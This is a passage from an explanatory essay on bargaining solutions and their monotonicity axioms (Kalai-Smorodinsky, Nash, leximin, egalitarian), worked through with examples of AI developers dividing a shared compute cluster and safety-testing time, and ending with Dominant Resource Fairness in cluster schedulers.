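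This gives the rule some support, but other rules pass the same test. One of them maximizes the sum of payoffs after scaling each developer's best payoff to 1. It would give A all the compute it can use and leave B with a third of the pool. Nalebuff needs a further axiom, reciprocity, to reach the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

In *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, Rachmilevitch (2011) also compares gains and sacrifices, using one rule that gives everyone the same absolute gain and another that leaves everyone the same absolute distance from their ideal payoff. If the whole pool would give A a payoff of 2 and B a payoff of 1, the equal-gain rule gives A a third of the pool and the equal-loss rule gives A two-thirds. He requires each party to get at least the lower of its payoffs under these two rules, and proves that for two parties, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution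 is the only scale-invariant rule that meets this requirement.

If we rescale the payoffs so that both ideal payoffs are equal, the equal-gain and equal-loss rules both choose the Kalai-Smorodinsky division. The requirement then guarantees each party at least its payoff from that division, and because the division is efficient, no other choice is possible. This proof will not convince someone who thinks losses from an ideal are meaningless, since the requirement already assumes that they matter. But it does show that the ideal payoffs provide a scale that does not depend on the analyst's choice of units. Without a common unit, an operator cannot tell from the raw numbers whether A's sacrifice is bigger than B's.

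Ideal payoffs may also matter in negotiations themselves. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2004), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, study a procedure in which both players start by making claims. A player accepts a compromise only if it can't do better by pressing its claim in an ultimatum, and whoever resists the other's claim least gets to propose the compromise. If the players cannot revise their claims, they make compatible ones and end up at the Nash solution. If they can revise them freely, they start by claiming their ideal payoffs, the most each could get, and end up at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

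However, a party's ideal payoff should count only outcomes the other party would accept, which is why A's older cluster lowers B's ideal payoff. Nalebuff argues that a sacrifice measured from an outcome the other party would refuse would be artificially large. In *Individual monotonicity and the leximin solution*, Chen (2000) also finds that individual monotonicity is a much stronger axiom if it takes account of all feasible points, including those that leave someone worse off than they would be under disagreement.

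On a shared cluster, someone has to estimate what each developer could do with the whole pool. This is difficult in practice because a developer may never have used the whole pool and may be tempted to exaggerate what it could do with it.

### What replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives up Nash's axiom but still satisfies the weaker version, which applies when the ideal point stays fixed. The choice therefore can't change arbitrarily when the operator adds or removes options without moving the ideal point.

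Xu and Yoshihara add a condition for the opposite change. If new options appear but the ideal point does not move and the old choice is still efficient, the rule should keep that choice, because any move away from it would hurt somebody. For two parties, this condition together with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution without a monotonicity axiom.

The Nash solution violates this condition in the second, third and fourth rows of the table, where it no longer selects the equal payoffs of 0.75 even though they are still efficient. Either rule can look more rational, depending on the starting point. If the developers are dividing a new cluster, B has no special claim to 0.75, and a large gain for A may seem worth a smaller loss for B. If they already have a working agreement, B can reasonably object to a lower payoff caused by flexibility that only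 helps A.

### Requiring a better fallback to help

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can also be derived from a condition on the disagreement point. Rachmilevitch (2010), in *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*, requires that a party get strictly more when its disagreement payoff rises and nothing else changes, unless everyone can have their ideal payoff at once. He shows that only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies this condition together with efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and the weak form of independence that applies when the ideal point is fixed.

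The word "strictly" rules out the Nash solution. Take the two partitions before the upgrade, and suppose A acquires old machines worth 0.1 to it as a fallback. The Nash solution stays at (0.75, 0.75), because the frontier's corner there is too sharp for A's slightly better fallback to move the solution. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (0.76, 0.71).

The proof uses the same effect. Suppose a rule meets the conditions but gives B more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does. We first trim the feasible set to the disagreement point, each party's best outcome, the rule's choice and the lotteries between them. This doesn't move the ideal point, so the rule's choice must stay the same. We then raise B's disagreement payoff until the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution of the new problem is the division the rule chose before. After another trim, the new problem is symmetric up to a change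 of units, so the rule has to choose that division again. This is a contradiction, because B should receive strictly more when its disagreement payoff rises.

Rachmilevitch calls the new requirement a fairness axiom. It is persuasive if the parties are entitled to benefit from their outside options. But an operator who thinks private hardware should not affect a developer's share would reject it and need one of the other arguments to justify the rule.

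### Can a compromise protect B?

No rule can satisfy both individual monotonicity and Nash's independence axiom while keeping efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. As a compromise, Rachmilevitch proposes in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that each party should get at least the lower of its payoffs under the two solutions. After the partition upgrade, this means at least 0.769 for A and 0.7 for B.

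Adding independence of irrelevant alternatives to this requirement leaves only the Nash solution, while adding individual monotonicity instead leaves only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions satisfy efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, but neither result needs to assume these properties separately.

Rachmilevitch also describes a rule that lies between the two. It first gives each party the lower of its two payoffs, then applies the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to what is left, with those payoffs as the new disagreement point. On the upgraded partitions, it gives about (0.88, 0.73). A does much better than under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The compromise reduces B's loss but still leaves B below its old 0.75. By the 1975 theorem, every rule of this kind must violate the axiom in some case.

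### Monotonic rules with unequal shares

A consortium may want to keep individual monotonicity but drop symmetry, perhaps because A paid for two-thirds of the machines. Peters and Tijs (1985), in *Characterization of all individually monotonic bargaining solutions*, describe every individually monotonic rule that is efficient and scale invariant and never leaves anyone below the disagreement point.

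Each of these rules corresponds to a curve on the rescaled graph, where the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). The curve starts on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1) and ends at (1, 1), and neither developer's payoff falls along the way. The rule picks the point where the curve crosses the frontier. If the feasible set grows and the ideal point stays fixed, the crossing moves further along the curve, so neither developer is worse off. If a developer's payoff did fall along part of the curve, some expansions of the feasible set would make that developer worse off. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution uses the straight line from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1), which is the only curve that treats the developers symmetrically.

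The consortium could use a straight line from (0.667, 0.333) to (1, 1), which gives A two-thirds of a single uniform pool. With the two partitions, it gives A 0.8 and B 0.6 before the upgrade, and A about 0.87 and B about 0.74 after it. Under the weighted Nash solution with the same two-to-one weights, the upgrade would still reduce B's payoff from 0.75 to 0.7.

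## Does the axiom survive with three or more developers, or when a newcomer arrives?

The 1975 theorem covers two developers. When a third developer, C, shares the pool, the condition that "the others' possibilities stay the same" can mean either that each developer's best possible payoff stays the same, or that A and B can still reach the same combinations of payoffs together. Individual monotonicity therefore splits into two axioms, and only one of them is compatible with efficiency.

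Fixing the ideal point gives restricted monotonicity, the axiom that Roth used. (Strong monotonicity, a more demanding axiom, drops the condition on the ideal point.)

The other version comes from *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983). *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* (Driesen, 2016) gives the exact wording. It applies to C when the feasible set grows but the pairs of payoffs that A and B could have together, whatever C gets, stay the same. C must then not end up with less. With only two developers, the pairs are replaced by the range of payoffs the other developer could have, so this version is the same as the 1975 axiom.

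In an earlier paper, *The Asymmetric Leximin Solution* (2012), Driesen describes Imai's axiom as a guarantee that nobody can gain by destroying their own utility. Without that guarantee, C might gain by making its own software worse.

### Why restricted monotonicity is too much to ask

Suppose there are two clusters of equal size. The software of A and B runs only on the first cluster, and C's runs only on the second. Each developer gets a payoff of 1 from a whole cluster and cannot use more than one cluster's worth of machines. The feasible payoffs are those with

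u_A + u_B ≤ 1 and u_C ≤ 1.

The operator then makes all the machines interchangeable, so the limits become

u_A + u_B + u_C ≤ 2, with no payoff above 1.

Every division that was possible before is still possible, and each developer's best possible payoff is still 1, so restricted monotonicity requires that nobody lose. Before the change, efficiency gives C a payoff of 1, because nobody else can use the second cluster. After the change, the three developers are in identical positions, so symmetry and efficiency give each 2/3. C therefore loses a third of a cluster under any efficient and symmetric rule, which violates restricted monotonicity.

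This is essentially Roth's proof, although his smaller set contains fewer options. The proof also works for larger groups. With n developers and n − 1 clusters' worth of machines, the developer who was previously guaranteed a full cluster gets only (n − 1)/n of one.

*The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* (García-Segarra and Ginés-Vilar, 2015) proved that dropping symmetry does not help. Changing the starting point shows why. Suppose the second cluster could run only A's software, or only B's, while the other two developers shared the first. Efficiency would then give A or B, respectively, a payoff of 1. All three starting points lead to the same set once the machines are interchangeable, so restricted monotonicity would require a payoff of 1 for everybody, which takes three clusters rather than two. A consortium therefore can't solve the problem by giving its members unequal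 weights.

The operator could still protect C by making the old division the new disagreement point. That division already uses every machine, which would leave nothing to negotiate, so C would keep its cluster. But A and B would gain nothing from an upgrade that lets them use C's machines.

### What equal fractions can waste

The plain Kalai-Smorodinsky solution applies the equal-fractions rule to any number of developers. It satisfies restricted monotonicity, symmetry and scale invariance, so by Roth's theorem it cannot always be efficient.

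With the two separate clusters, the operator raises all three payoffs together until they reach 1/2. The first cluster is then full, so A and B cannot both get more. C also has to stop at 1/2, which leaves half of the second cluster idle even though nobody else can use it. Once the machines are interchangeable, everyone gets 2/3. C gains from the change only because the rule had limited it to 1/2 before. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) uses the same example with the parties in a different order.

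The lottery argument that proved efficiency for two developers fails with three. When each developer has 1/2, C could have more, but a lottery that occasionally gave A its best payoff would leave B with less.

If the operator can leave machines idle, the plain solution still has a weaker form of efficiency, meaning that no other division makes all three developers better off. It is fully efficient if a developer can also always give up a little and make each of the others slightly better off, since any spare capacity could then benefit everyone. This second condition holds when all the developers can use more of a single pool.

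In Roth's own example, the smaller set contains only lotteries between no agreement and two outcomes, (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). C's payoff is then always the sum of the other two, so the three payoffs can be equal only at zero. Everyone stays at the disagreement point, and all the possible gains are wasted. An operator that can leave some of C's machines idle avoids this result.

Chen and Hooker describe another extreme case, which Hooker raised in 2013. In it, one party cannot gain if all the others do, so equal fractions again leave everyone at the disagreement point. For example, C's model might need the whole team of safety testers for a season, while A's and B's smaller models could both be tested in one season. If there is only one season before launch and the developers refuse to draw lots, the rule would leave all three models untested.

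This can happen only when the feasible set is not convex. If the team alternates between C's model and the other two, each developer gets half of its best possible payoff. Chen and Hooker count the case against the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in particular, but the Nash solution is not much help either. Without alternation, at least one developer gains nothing in every division, so the product of the gains, which the Nash solution maximizes, is always zero.

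### Raising the payoffs that can still rise

Imai's solution avoids the waste by letting some developers continue after others have stopped. The operator can compute it as follows.

1. Rescale the payoffs so that each developer gets 0 under disagreement and 1 at best.
2. Raise all the payoffs together until at least one developer can't get more without someone else getting less.
3. Fix the payoffs of the developers who have stopped, and raise the others together until another one stops.
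4. Continue until nobody can rise, then undo the rescaling.

At least one developer stops in every round, so the procedure takes no more rounds than there are developers. The result is the leximin (lexicographic maximin) solution, which makes the lowest rescaled payoff as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. For two developers, it is the same as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

With the two separate clusters, A and B stop at 1/2 and C continues to 1, so no machine is idle. The improvement is sometimes smaller. In another of Goel and Krishnaswamy's examples, the plain solution gives (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and leximin gives (0.6, 0.6, 0.7).

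When the machines become interchangeable, leximin reduces C's payoff from 1 to 2/3. This violates restricted monotonicity but not Imai's axiom. Before the change, A and B could have at most 1 between them. Afterward, they could have 1 each if C got nothing, so C is not the only one whose possibilities have improved. The axiom does protect A, because if A got nothing, B and C could have 1 each both before and after the change. It protects B for the same reason, and both A's and B's payoffs rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

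Leximin always satisfies Imai's axiom. Suppose that C's options improve and the payoff pairs open to A and B stay the same. While C's payoff can still rise, C does not limit what A and B can get. If A could have more when we ignore C's payoff, a lottery that usually selects a division with more for C and occasionally one with more for A would benefit both. So if A's or B's payoff stops rising before C's, it stops at the same level as before the improvement. Everything C could previously have alongside those levels is still feasible, so C's payoff stops no lower than before. If C's best possible payoff has also risen, C's payoff climbs faster and reaches its old level while A's and B's are no higher than they were.

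### Why the other axioms lead to leximin

Imai proved that leximin is the only solution that satisfies this version of individual monotonicity together with efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance, and the weak form of independence that applies when the ideal point is fixed. The proof uses a chain of artificial problems, which we can follow for the two separate clusters.

- Start with a set in which no payoff exceeds 1 and the total is at most 1.5. Symmetry and efficiency give each developer 1/2.
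- Remove the divisions that give A and B more than 1 between them. The ideal point does not move and the equal division is still available, so the rule must keep it.
- Lift the limit on the total, which produces the actual set. Individual monotonicity, applied to each developer in turn, says that nobody gets less than 1/2. A and B have only 1 between them, so they get exactly 1/2 each, and efficiency gives C the whole second cluster.

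A shorter argument is possible in this case because A and B are in identical positions, but the chain also works for lopsided sets.

The last step works only if we count outcomes that are worse for A than disagreement, as Driesen's wording of the axiom does. While the total is limited to 1.5, B and C can have 1 each only if A's payoff is −0.5. If we left such outcomes out, lifting the limit would change the possibilities open to B and C, and the axiom would not protect A. Counting them is the stronger reading of individual monotonicity that Chen pointed out in 2000. An operator who excludes outcomes that a developer would refuse when calculating the ideal point may find it odd to include them here.

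Leximin also has a more direct justification, based on a property that Goel and Krishnaswamy discovered. When leximin is compared with another division, the worst-off developer who prefers the alternative always has more under leximin than the worst-off developer who prefers leximin has under the alternative. For example, if someone proposes (0.7, 0.3, 1) for the separate clusters, A prefers the proposal to its 0.5 under leximin, but B objects to getting only 0.3.

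The proof is by contradiction. If the worst-off objector to leximin had no more than the worst-off objector to the alternative, a small step toward the alternative would raise the first objector's payoff and lower only payoffs that are higher, which leximin's construction rules out.

Goel and Krishnaswamy use this property to design a game in which developers who know each other's preferences reach the leximin division even if the operator does not know their payoffs. Each developer proposes a division, and the proposals then compete in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. However, they assume that any developer's best outcome leaves the others with nothing. That isn't true of the separate clusters, where C can have a whole cluster without taking anything from A or B.

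*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) applies the plain solution to training a predictor that serves several groups of people. It maximizes the smallest relative improvement of any group and mentions leximin as a way to refine the choice, which matters when several divisions have the same minimum. On the separate clusters, for example, the smallest payoff is 1/2 whether C gets 0.5, 0.8 or 1.

Monotonicity is harder to define for rules that can select several divisions at once. For example, the rule that maximizes the sum of the rescaled payoffs selects every division that fills both of the separate clusters, from (1, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1). If this range changed, it would be unclear what counts as a loss for A. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) finds no obvious extension of the monotonicity axiom to such rules and instead uses the weak form of independence to derive the sum rule.

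### When a newcomer joins a fixed pool

So far, the group has stayed the same while its options improved. Population monotonicity instead keeps the pool fixed and requires that no earlier member gain when a newcomer joins. *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989) presents this as a form of solidarity, in that the newcomer's claims are as legitimate as everyone else's, so all the earlier members should share the responsibility of meeting them. To make the comparison exact, the axiom assumes that if the newcomer got nothing, the others would have the same options as before. The same requirement means that nobody who stays should lose when a developer leaves, a test that also applies to cluster rules such as dominant resource fairness.

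Suppose A and B split a single uniform pool equally. C then joins, but it can use at most half the pool, which would give it a payoff of 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A and B 40% of the pool each and C 20%, so all three have a payoff of 0.4. The Nash solution gives each developer a third of the pool, for payoffs of 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67. A and B give up part of their shares under either rule, but they give up more under the Nash solution.

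The plain Kalai-Smorodinsky solution always satisfies population monotonicity. C's arrival does not change the best possible payoffs of A and B. If all three can get the same fraction of their best payoffs, A and B could already get that fraction without C, so the common fraction can't rise when C joins.

In *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population*, Thomson proved that this is the only rule that satisfies population monotonicity together with efficiency, scale invariance, anonymity and continuity. Anonymity means that the developers' names don't matter, and continuity means that a tiny change in the feasible set cannot make the division jump. Efficiency has to be the weaker kind here, which rules out a division only if another would make every developer better off.

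We can prove the result for two developers by imagining a third. We rescale the payoffs so that A's and B's best payoffs are 1 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (k, k). We then suppose that the ordered pairs (B, C) and (C, A) can reach the same pairs of payoffs as (A, B). All three developers can also get k at once, and they can use lotteries between these options.

Rotating the developers' names leaves the problem unchanged, so anonymity requires equal payoffs. An equal division can't give anyone more than k, because if it did, A and B could have exceeded (k, k) without C. The rule must therefore give each of the three developers k. Neither A nor B may gain from C's arrival, so each must have had at least k before. Since (k, k) is efficient for two developers, they had exactly k.

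The theorem leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution without any axiom about improved options, so an operator who cares more about newcomers than about upgrades has a separate reason to use the rule. But the proof depends on a hypothetical newcomer whose needs fit those of the existing developers perfectly. The rule can also still leave capacity idle in larger groups.

### A newcomer can help an earlier member

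Leximin and the Nash solution do not always satisfy population monotonicity. With the two partitions before the scheduler upgrade, A and B each get 0.75. Suppose B also needs safety testers in proportion to its payoff, with the whole team required for a payoff of 1, and A needs none. C then arrives and needs only the testers, so B's and C's payoffs cannot add up to more than 1.

| Situation | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff |
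|---|---|---|---|
| Before C arrives, under all three rules | 0.75 | 0.75 | – |
| Plain Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Leximin solution | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Nash solution | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

With less testing time, B has less use for its compute, and A can take over some of it. A therefore gains from C's arrival under both leximin and the Nash solution, while only B loses. Under the plain Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A's payoff falls by a third to 0.5. This helps nobody, because A could get 0.83 without taking anything from B or C.

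The only efficient division in which neither A nor B gains lets them keep 0.75 each and leaves C with 0.25. That is hard to reconcile with treating a newcomer's claims as equally legitimate. For an operator who wants to treat C equally, leximin seems the better choice here, since A's gain takes nothing from the others. B may still resent it, because A benefits from a shortage that only B has to deal with.

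The conflict also arises when each developer needs an unbroken block of time, for example with a team of testers. *Resource-monotonicity and population-monotonicity in connected cake-cutting* (Segal-Halevi and Sziklai) studies this problem for a resource whose parts are worth different amounts to different people. It shows that no efficient rule can satisfy population monotonicity while guaranteeing each of n people at least 1/n of the total value by their own estimate. A rule that gives everyone the same fraction of the value they place on the whole resource does satisfy population monotonicity, but it is efficient only in the weaker sense.

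## Should every developer gain from any improvement?

When the operator lifts a cap that held B to half the pool, A's share under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution falls by a sixth of the pool. Individual monotonicity allows this because B's best possible payoff has risen. Strong monotonicity forbids it, because it requires that no developer lose, including those whose own options did not improve, whenever the feasible set grows and the disagreement point stays the same.

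No fully efficient rule can satisfy strong monotonicity, even with only two developers. Suppose a cluster supplies 100 GPU-hours a day (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains most AI models), and each developer's payoff is the number of hours it uses. If B's software can use only 10 of these hours, an efficient rule must give A at least 90. If instead A's software can use only 10, the rule must give B at least 90. Now suppose that, in each case, the limited developer rewrites its software so it can use the whole cluster. Both cases then have the same feasible set, so strong monotonicity would require the rule to give each developer at least 90 of the 100 hours, which is impossible.

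The axiom is compatible with weak efficiency. When B can use only 10 hours, a rule that gives each developer 10 leaves 80 hours idle, but it is still weakly efficient because no other division would make both developers better off.

### From strong monotonicity to equal gains

Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, worked out which rules strong monotonicity leads to. According to Xu and Yoshihara, weak efficiency and strong monotonicity together allow any rule that follows a fixed curve. The curve starts at the disagreement point, neither payoff falls along it, and the rule picks the last feasible point on it. The individually monotonic rules in Peters and Tijs's classification also follow curves, but on a graph rescaled to make the ideal payoffs equal. Under strong monotonicity, the curve stays fixed when the ideal point moves, so a bystander cannot lose.

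Suppose we also require that the choice stay the same when everyone changes units together, for example from GPU-hours to GPU-minutes. The curve must then be a straight line, and the developers' gains are always in the same ratio:

x_A = d_A + t × p_A and x_B = d_B + t × p_B,

where p_A and p_B are fixed weights and t is as large as the feasible set allows. These rules are called proportional solutions. If we add symmetry, the weights are equal and the rule is the egalitarian solution, the highest feasible division that gives every developer the same absolute gain.

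Kıbrıs proves the egalitarian result for two parties. The proof assumes that adding a constant to all of one developer's payoffs, including its disagreement payoff, raises its result by the same constant. We can therefore set both disagreement payoffs to 0, and the egalitarian solution is then (k, k) for some k. Symmetry and weak efficiency require the rule to choose (k, k) from the square with corners at (0, 0), (k, 0), (k, k) and (0, k). The actual feasible set contains this square, so by strong monotonicity each developer gets at least k. If (k, k) is fully efficient, no other division gives both developers at least k, so the rule must choose (k, k).

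In the remaining case, (k, k) is only weakly efficient, as with the 10 hours each. Suppose the rule gave A the idle hours, so that the division was (90, 10), and B's software then improved slightly, so that B could use 11 hours as long as A used no more than 11. The division (11, 11) is fully efficient in this larger set, so the rule must choose it by the first part of the proof. A would then fall from 90 hours to 11 after an improvement, which strong monotonicity forbids. The rule must therefore leave the 80 hours idle in the original problem.

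An operator could avoid the waste by applying leximin to the raw hours, which lets A continue to 90 hours after B stops at 10. But if B later became able to use the whole cluster, A would drop to 50. A avoids this loss under the egalitarian solution only because it never receives the extra 80 hours.

As with the plain Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for larger groups, nothing is wasted when everyone shares a single pool that each can use fully. Carvalho (2021), in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, considers such a pool a natural setting for bargaining because it describes goods that everyone wants more of.

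### Other arguments for the same rules

Carvalho also describes Roth's version of Kalai's theorem, which does not assume strong monotonicity. It combines Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives with a form of individual monotonicity and three milder conditions: a common change of units must not matter, everyone must gain something, and a tiny change in the feasible set must not make the division jump. Only proportional solutions satisfy all five. Nash's axiom and individual monotonicity are therefore compatible if we give up scale invariance and accept weak efficiency. Carvalho proves that the condition about jumps is unnecessary if the frontier always slopes.

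Another argument concerns negotiations that take place in stages. The developers first bargain over a smaller set of options, then treat the result as the disagreement point for the full set. The final division should be the same as if they had negotiated everything at once. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* notes that Kalai called this axiom "step-by-step negotiations".

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fails this test when the operator caps B at half the pool. Under the cap, A gets two-thirds. If that division becomes the new disagreement point, lifting the cap leaves nothing to negotiate and A keeps its two-thirds. If the developers wait until the cap is gone, they split the pool equally. So A will want to settle before the cap is lifted, and B will want to wait. The egalitarian solution gives each of them half in both cases.

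This axiom also helps explain strong monotonicity. If the first stage sets each developer's disagreement payoff for the second, and no stage can leave a developer below its disagreement payoff, then no developer can lose when the second stage adds options.

Bossert and Peters (2021), in *Individual disagreement point concavity and the bargaining problem*, instead derive the proportional solutions from a condition on fallbacks that weakens an earlier axiom about uncertainty. For example, if A does not yet know whether its old cluster will work again, an agreement based on A's average fallback should leave nobody worse off than waiting to find out.

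The result also extends to situations where some of the developers could cooperate without the rest. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) defines a family of egalitarian solutions for these situations and shows that they are the only monotonic solutions that satisfy some other weak axioms.

### The cost is scale invariance

The egalitarian solution compares A's gain with B's, so it depends on the units in which their payoffs are measured. If B switches to units half as large, all its payoff numbers double and its share of a single uniform pool falls from half to a third, even though neither the cluster nor anyone's needs have changed.

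A cleverer rule could not avoid this. Suppose a rule is scale invariant and strongly monotonic and splits the uniform pool equally. If we double A's numbers, the rule must give A 1 and B 0.5. If we double B's instead, it must give A 0.5 and B 1. Now take a feasible set whose frontier runs from (0, 1) through (2/3, 2/3) to (1, 0). This set fits inside both stretched triangles, so by strong monotonicity the first triangle limits B to at most 0.5 and the second limits A to at most 0.5. But both could have 2/3, so the rule is not even weakly efficient.

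The same argument applies to any split of the uniform pool that gives both developers something, but not to a rule that always gives one developer as much as possible and leaves the other at its disagreement payoff. Kıbrıs calls this the dictatorial rule and notes that it is scale invariant and strongly monotonic. A consortium that rejects dictatorship therefore needs a common unit if it wants strong monotonicity.

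Unequal weights still require a common unit. Samet (1985) shows in *An Axiomatization of the Egalitarian Solutions* that a weighted egalitarian solution is the equal-weight solution with the payoffs rescaled. Giving A twice B's gain is the same as counting A's payoff in units twice as large and then equalizing. Members who argue about weights are therefore also arguing about the unit, and they should settle both together.

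### What could competing developers count?

An equal-gain rule gives more of the pool to developers who gain less per hour, as measured in the chosen unit, so it is fairly easy to predict which unit each developer will prefer.

GPU-hours are the simplest unit because the operator can measure them directly. Anyone who uses them assumes that an hour is worth the same to every developer. If A needs 3,000 GPU-hours for a training run and B needs 1,000, B can complete three times as many runs as A with the same number of hours. This unit favors developers with efficient software or small models.

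If the developers count completed training runs, A gets three-quarters of the pool instead of half. Counting runs assumes that they are all equally valuable, which is hard to believe if A is training a large general model and B is testing small variations. It favors developers with large models, but also those with slow software, and it gives everyone a reason to bundle their work into fewer, larger runs.

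For safety testing, the developers could measure each developer's gain by the share of its test plan that the testers complete. Suppose A's plan takes 300 hours, B's takes 100, and the team has 200 hours. The testers complete half of each plan, so A receives 150 hours and B receives 50. This split assumes that both plans are equally well judged, and it favors the developer with the longer plan, whether the plan is long because the model is risky or because someone padded it.

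The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would measure each developer's gain against the most the team could do for it. The team could complete only two-thirds of A's plan even if it did nothing else, so A would get about 133 hours and B about 67. If the team later grew, this measure would change, whereas a share of a fixed plan would still represent the same amount of work.

The last candidate is the reduction in expected harm, which weighs each possible accident by its probability and severity. It assumes somebody can estimate these numbers for different models on the same scale. Even with perfect estimates, equal gains would be a strange goal. Suppose an hour spent on A's model always prevents four times as much harm as an hour spent on B's. Equal reductions require 40 hours for A and 160 for B, so most of the testing goes to the model where it prevents less harm. Splitting the 200 hours equally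 would prevent over 50% more harm in total.

Safety mostly benefits the public, so there is little reason to give each developer an equal amount of it. If the consortium can estimate harm this well, it would make more sense to minimize total harm or reduce the largest remaining risk first. Chen and Hooker allow utility to be any measure of benefit that suits the context. They also think those in greatest need should have some priority, "but not at unlimited cost", which is a useful check on equal-gain rules in general.

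### Should anyone compare the payoffs?

Rachmilevitch asks why anyone would equate meaningless numbers. If payoffs have no common scale, equal gains and the largest total benefit are both meaningless, although they are among the most familiar ideas about fairness and efficiency. Chen and Hooker similarly criticize the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions for relying on scale invariance, which arguably rules out the comparisons people need to judge whether a division is fair.

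A consortium also does not avoid the issue entirely by refusing to choose a unit. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution counts each developer's best possible gain as 1 and then equalizes the gains. In practice, this treats the whole pool as equally valuable to a developer with urgent work and to one with almost nothing to run. If the consortium chooses a unit openly, its members can at least examine and dispute it.

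One argument against comparison is that it makes one developer's share depend on the other's circumstances. Rachmilevitch considers players who might lose their shares after bargaining. Suppose B has a 50% chance of losing its funding and being unable to use its machines. Every share is then worth half as much to B on average, so the egalitarian solution gives B two-thirds of the pool, and A loses machines because B's funder is unreliable. Under a scale-invariant rule, A's share stays the same.

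Another issue concerns the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of expensive tastes. Xu and Yoshihara, in their survey of nonconvex problems, distinguish a change of units from a real change in how much satisfaction someone gets from the same resources. If A decides to count only runs that meet a much higher standard, its payoff per machine falls, and an equal-gain rule gives it more machines to compensate. Dworkin thought that society should compensate people for bad luck, such as a handicap, but not for tastes they have developed. On a cluster, this would mean compensating a group whose scientific problem is inherently hard to compute, but not one that neglected its software.

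Following both halves of this principle is difficult. Xu and Yoshihara report that, in economies where people's productive skills differ, no efficient bargaining rule can both ignore changes in the intensity of tastes and ensure that nobody loses when skills improve. This result resembles the conflict between scale invariance and strong monotonicity.

The feasible set can sometimes provide a unit for comparing gains. Samet discusses a solution by the economist John Harsanyi, which uses weights under which the same division both equalizes the weighted gains and maximizes their total. For two developers, this gives the Nash solution. The weights come from the slope of the frontier, which is how much B loses when A gains a little. But the frontier can have a corner, as it does at (0.75, 0.75) with the two partitions before the upgrade. There, when either developer gains a little, the other loses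 three times as much, so many different weights fit equally well. Samet suggests that in such cases the comparison has to come from outside the feasible set. The weights also change with the feasible set, so using them does not prevent the upgrade from leaving B worse off.

### When one developer could achieve far more

Suppose the developers agree to count completed runs of similar value. With the whole pool for a year, A could complete 90 runs and B could complete 10. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each developer half the pool, so A completes 45 runs and B completes 5. The egalitarian solution gives A a tenth of the pool and B the rest, so each completes 9.

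| Situation | Egalitarian: A and B each | Kalai-Smorodinsky: A | Kalai-Smorodinsky: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9 | 45 | 5 |
| A's software becomes twice as fast | 9.5 | 90 | 5 |
| B's software becomes twice as fast | 16.4 | 45 | 10 |

The egalitarian solution almost doubles B's output at the start, but the pool produces only 18 runs instead of 50. That loss is hard to justify unless B's runs matter for some reason that a run count doesn't capture, in which case the consortium has probably chosen the wrong unit.

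Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a developer that makes its software faster keeps the entire benefit in this example. Under the egalitarian solution, the developers share every benefit equally, and A would do better to lend its engineers to B than to have them work on its own software. A gains only half a run if its own speed doubles, but more than seven if B's does, because B then needs fewer machines to keep up.

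## How does the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution appear in computer clusters?

Jobs on a shared cluster usually need several resources at once, such as processors (CPUs), memory and disk space, and the proportions differ from job to job. In *Dominant Resource Fairness*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011) proposed a rule for dividing these resources, known as DRF. Under assumptions that fit many clusters, DRF gives exactly the Kalai-Smorodinsky division. In *Tight Worst-Case Completion-Time Bounds for Dominant Resource Fairness*, Blue, Im and Lindermayr (2026) note that two major programs for managing clusters, Apache Mesos and Hadoop YARN, include DRF.

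### Needs in fixed proportions

DRF assumes that each developer needs resources in fixed proportions, which economists call Leontief preferences. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, give the example of a task that needs 2 CPUs and 1 GB of memory. A developer with 5 CPUs and 1.8 GB can run 1.8 of these tasks, and its last 1.4 CPUs are useless. In general, a developer that has amounts x₁, x₂, … of the resources and needs α₁, α₂, … per task can run

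min(x₁/α₁, x₂/α₂, …) tasks.

The formula allows fractions of a task, which is reasonable if a job consists of thousands of small ones.

Earlier schedulers mostly ignored these proportions. Hadoop, for example, divided machines into slots, each with a fixed amount of every resource, and shared out the slots. In a talk on their rule, *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, Ghodsi and colleagues showed data from a cluster of 2,000 machines at Facebook in 2010. Most tasks needed about 2 CPUs and 2 GB of memory, but some needed mainly CPUs and others mainly memory. When the researchers compared DRF with slots, a small number of slots left machines underused and a large number overloaded them.

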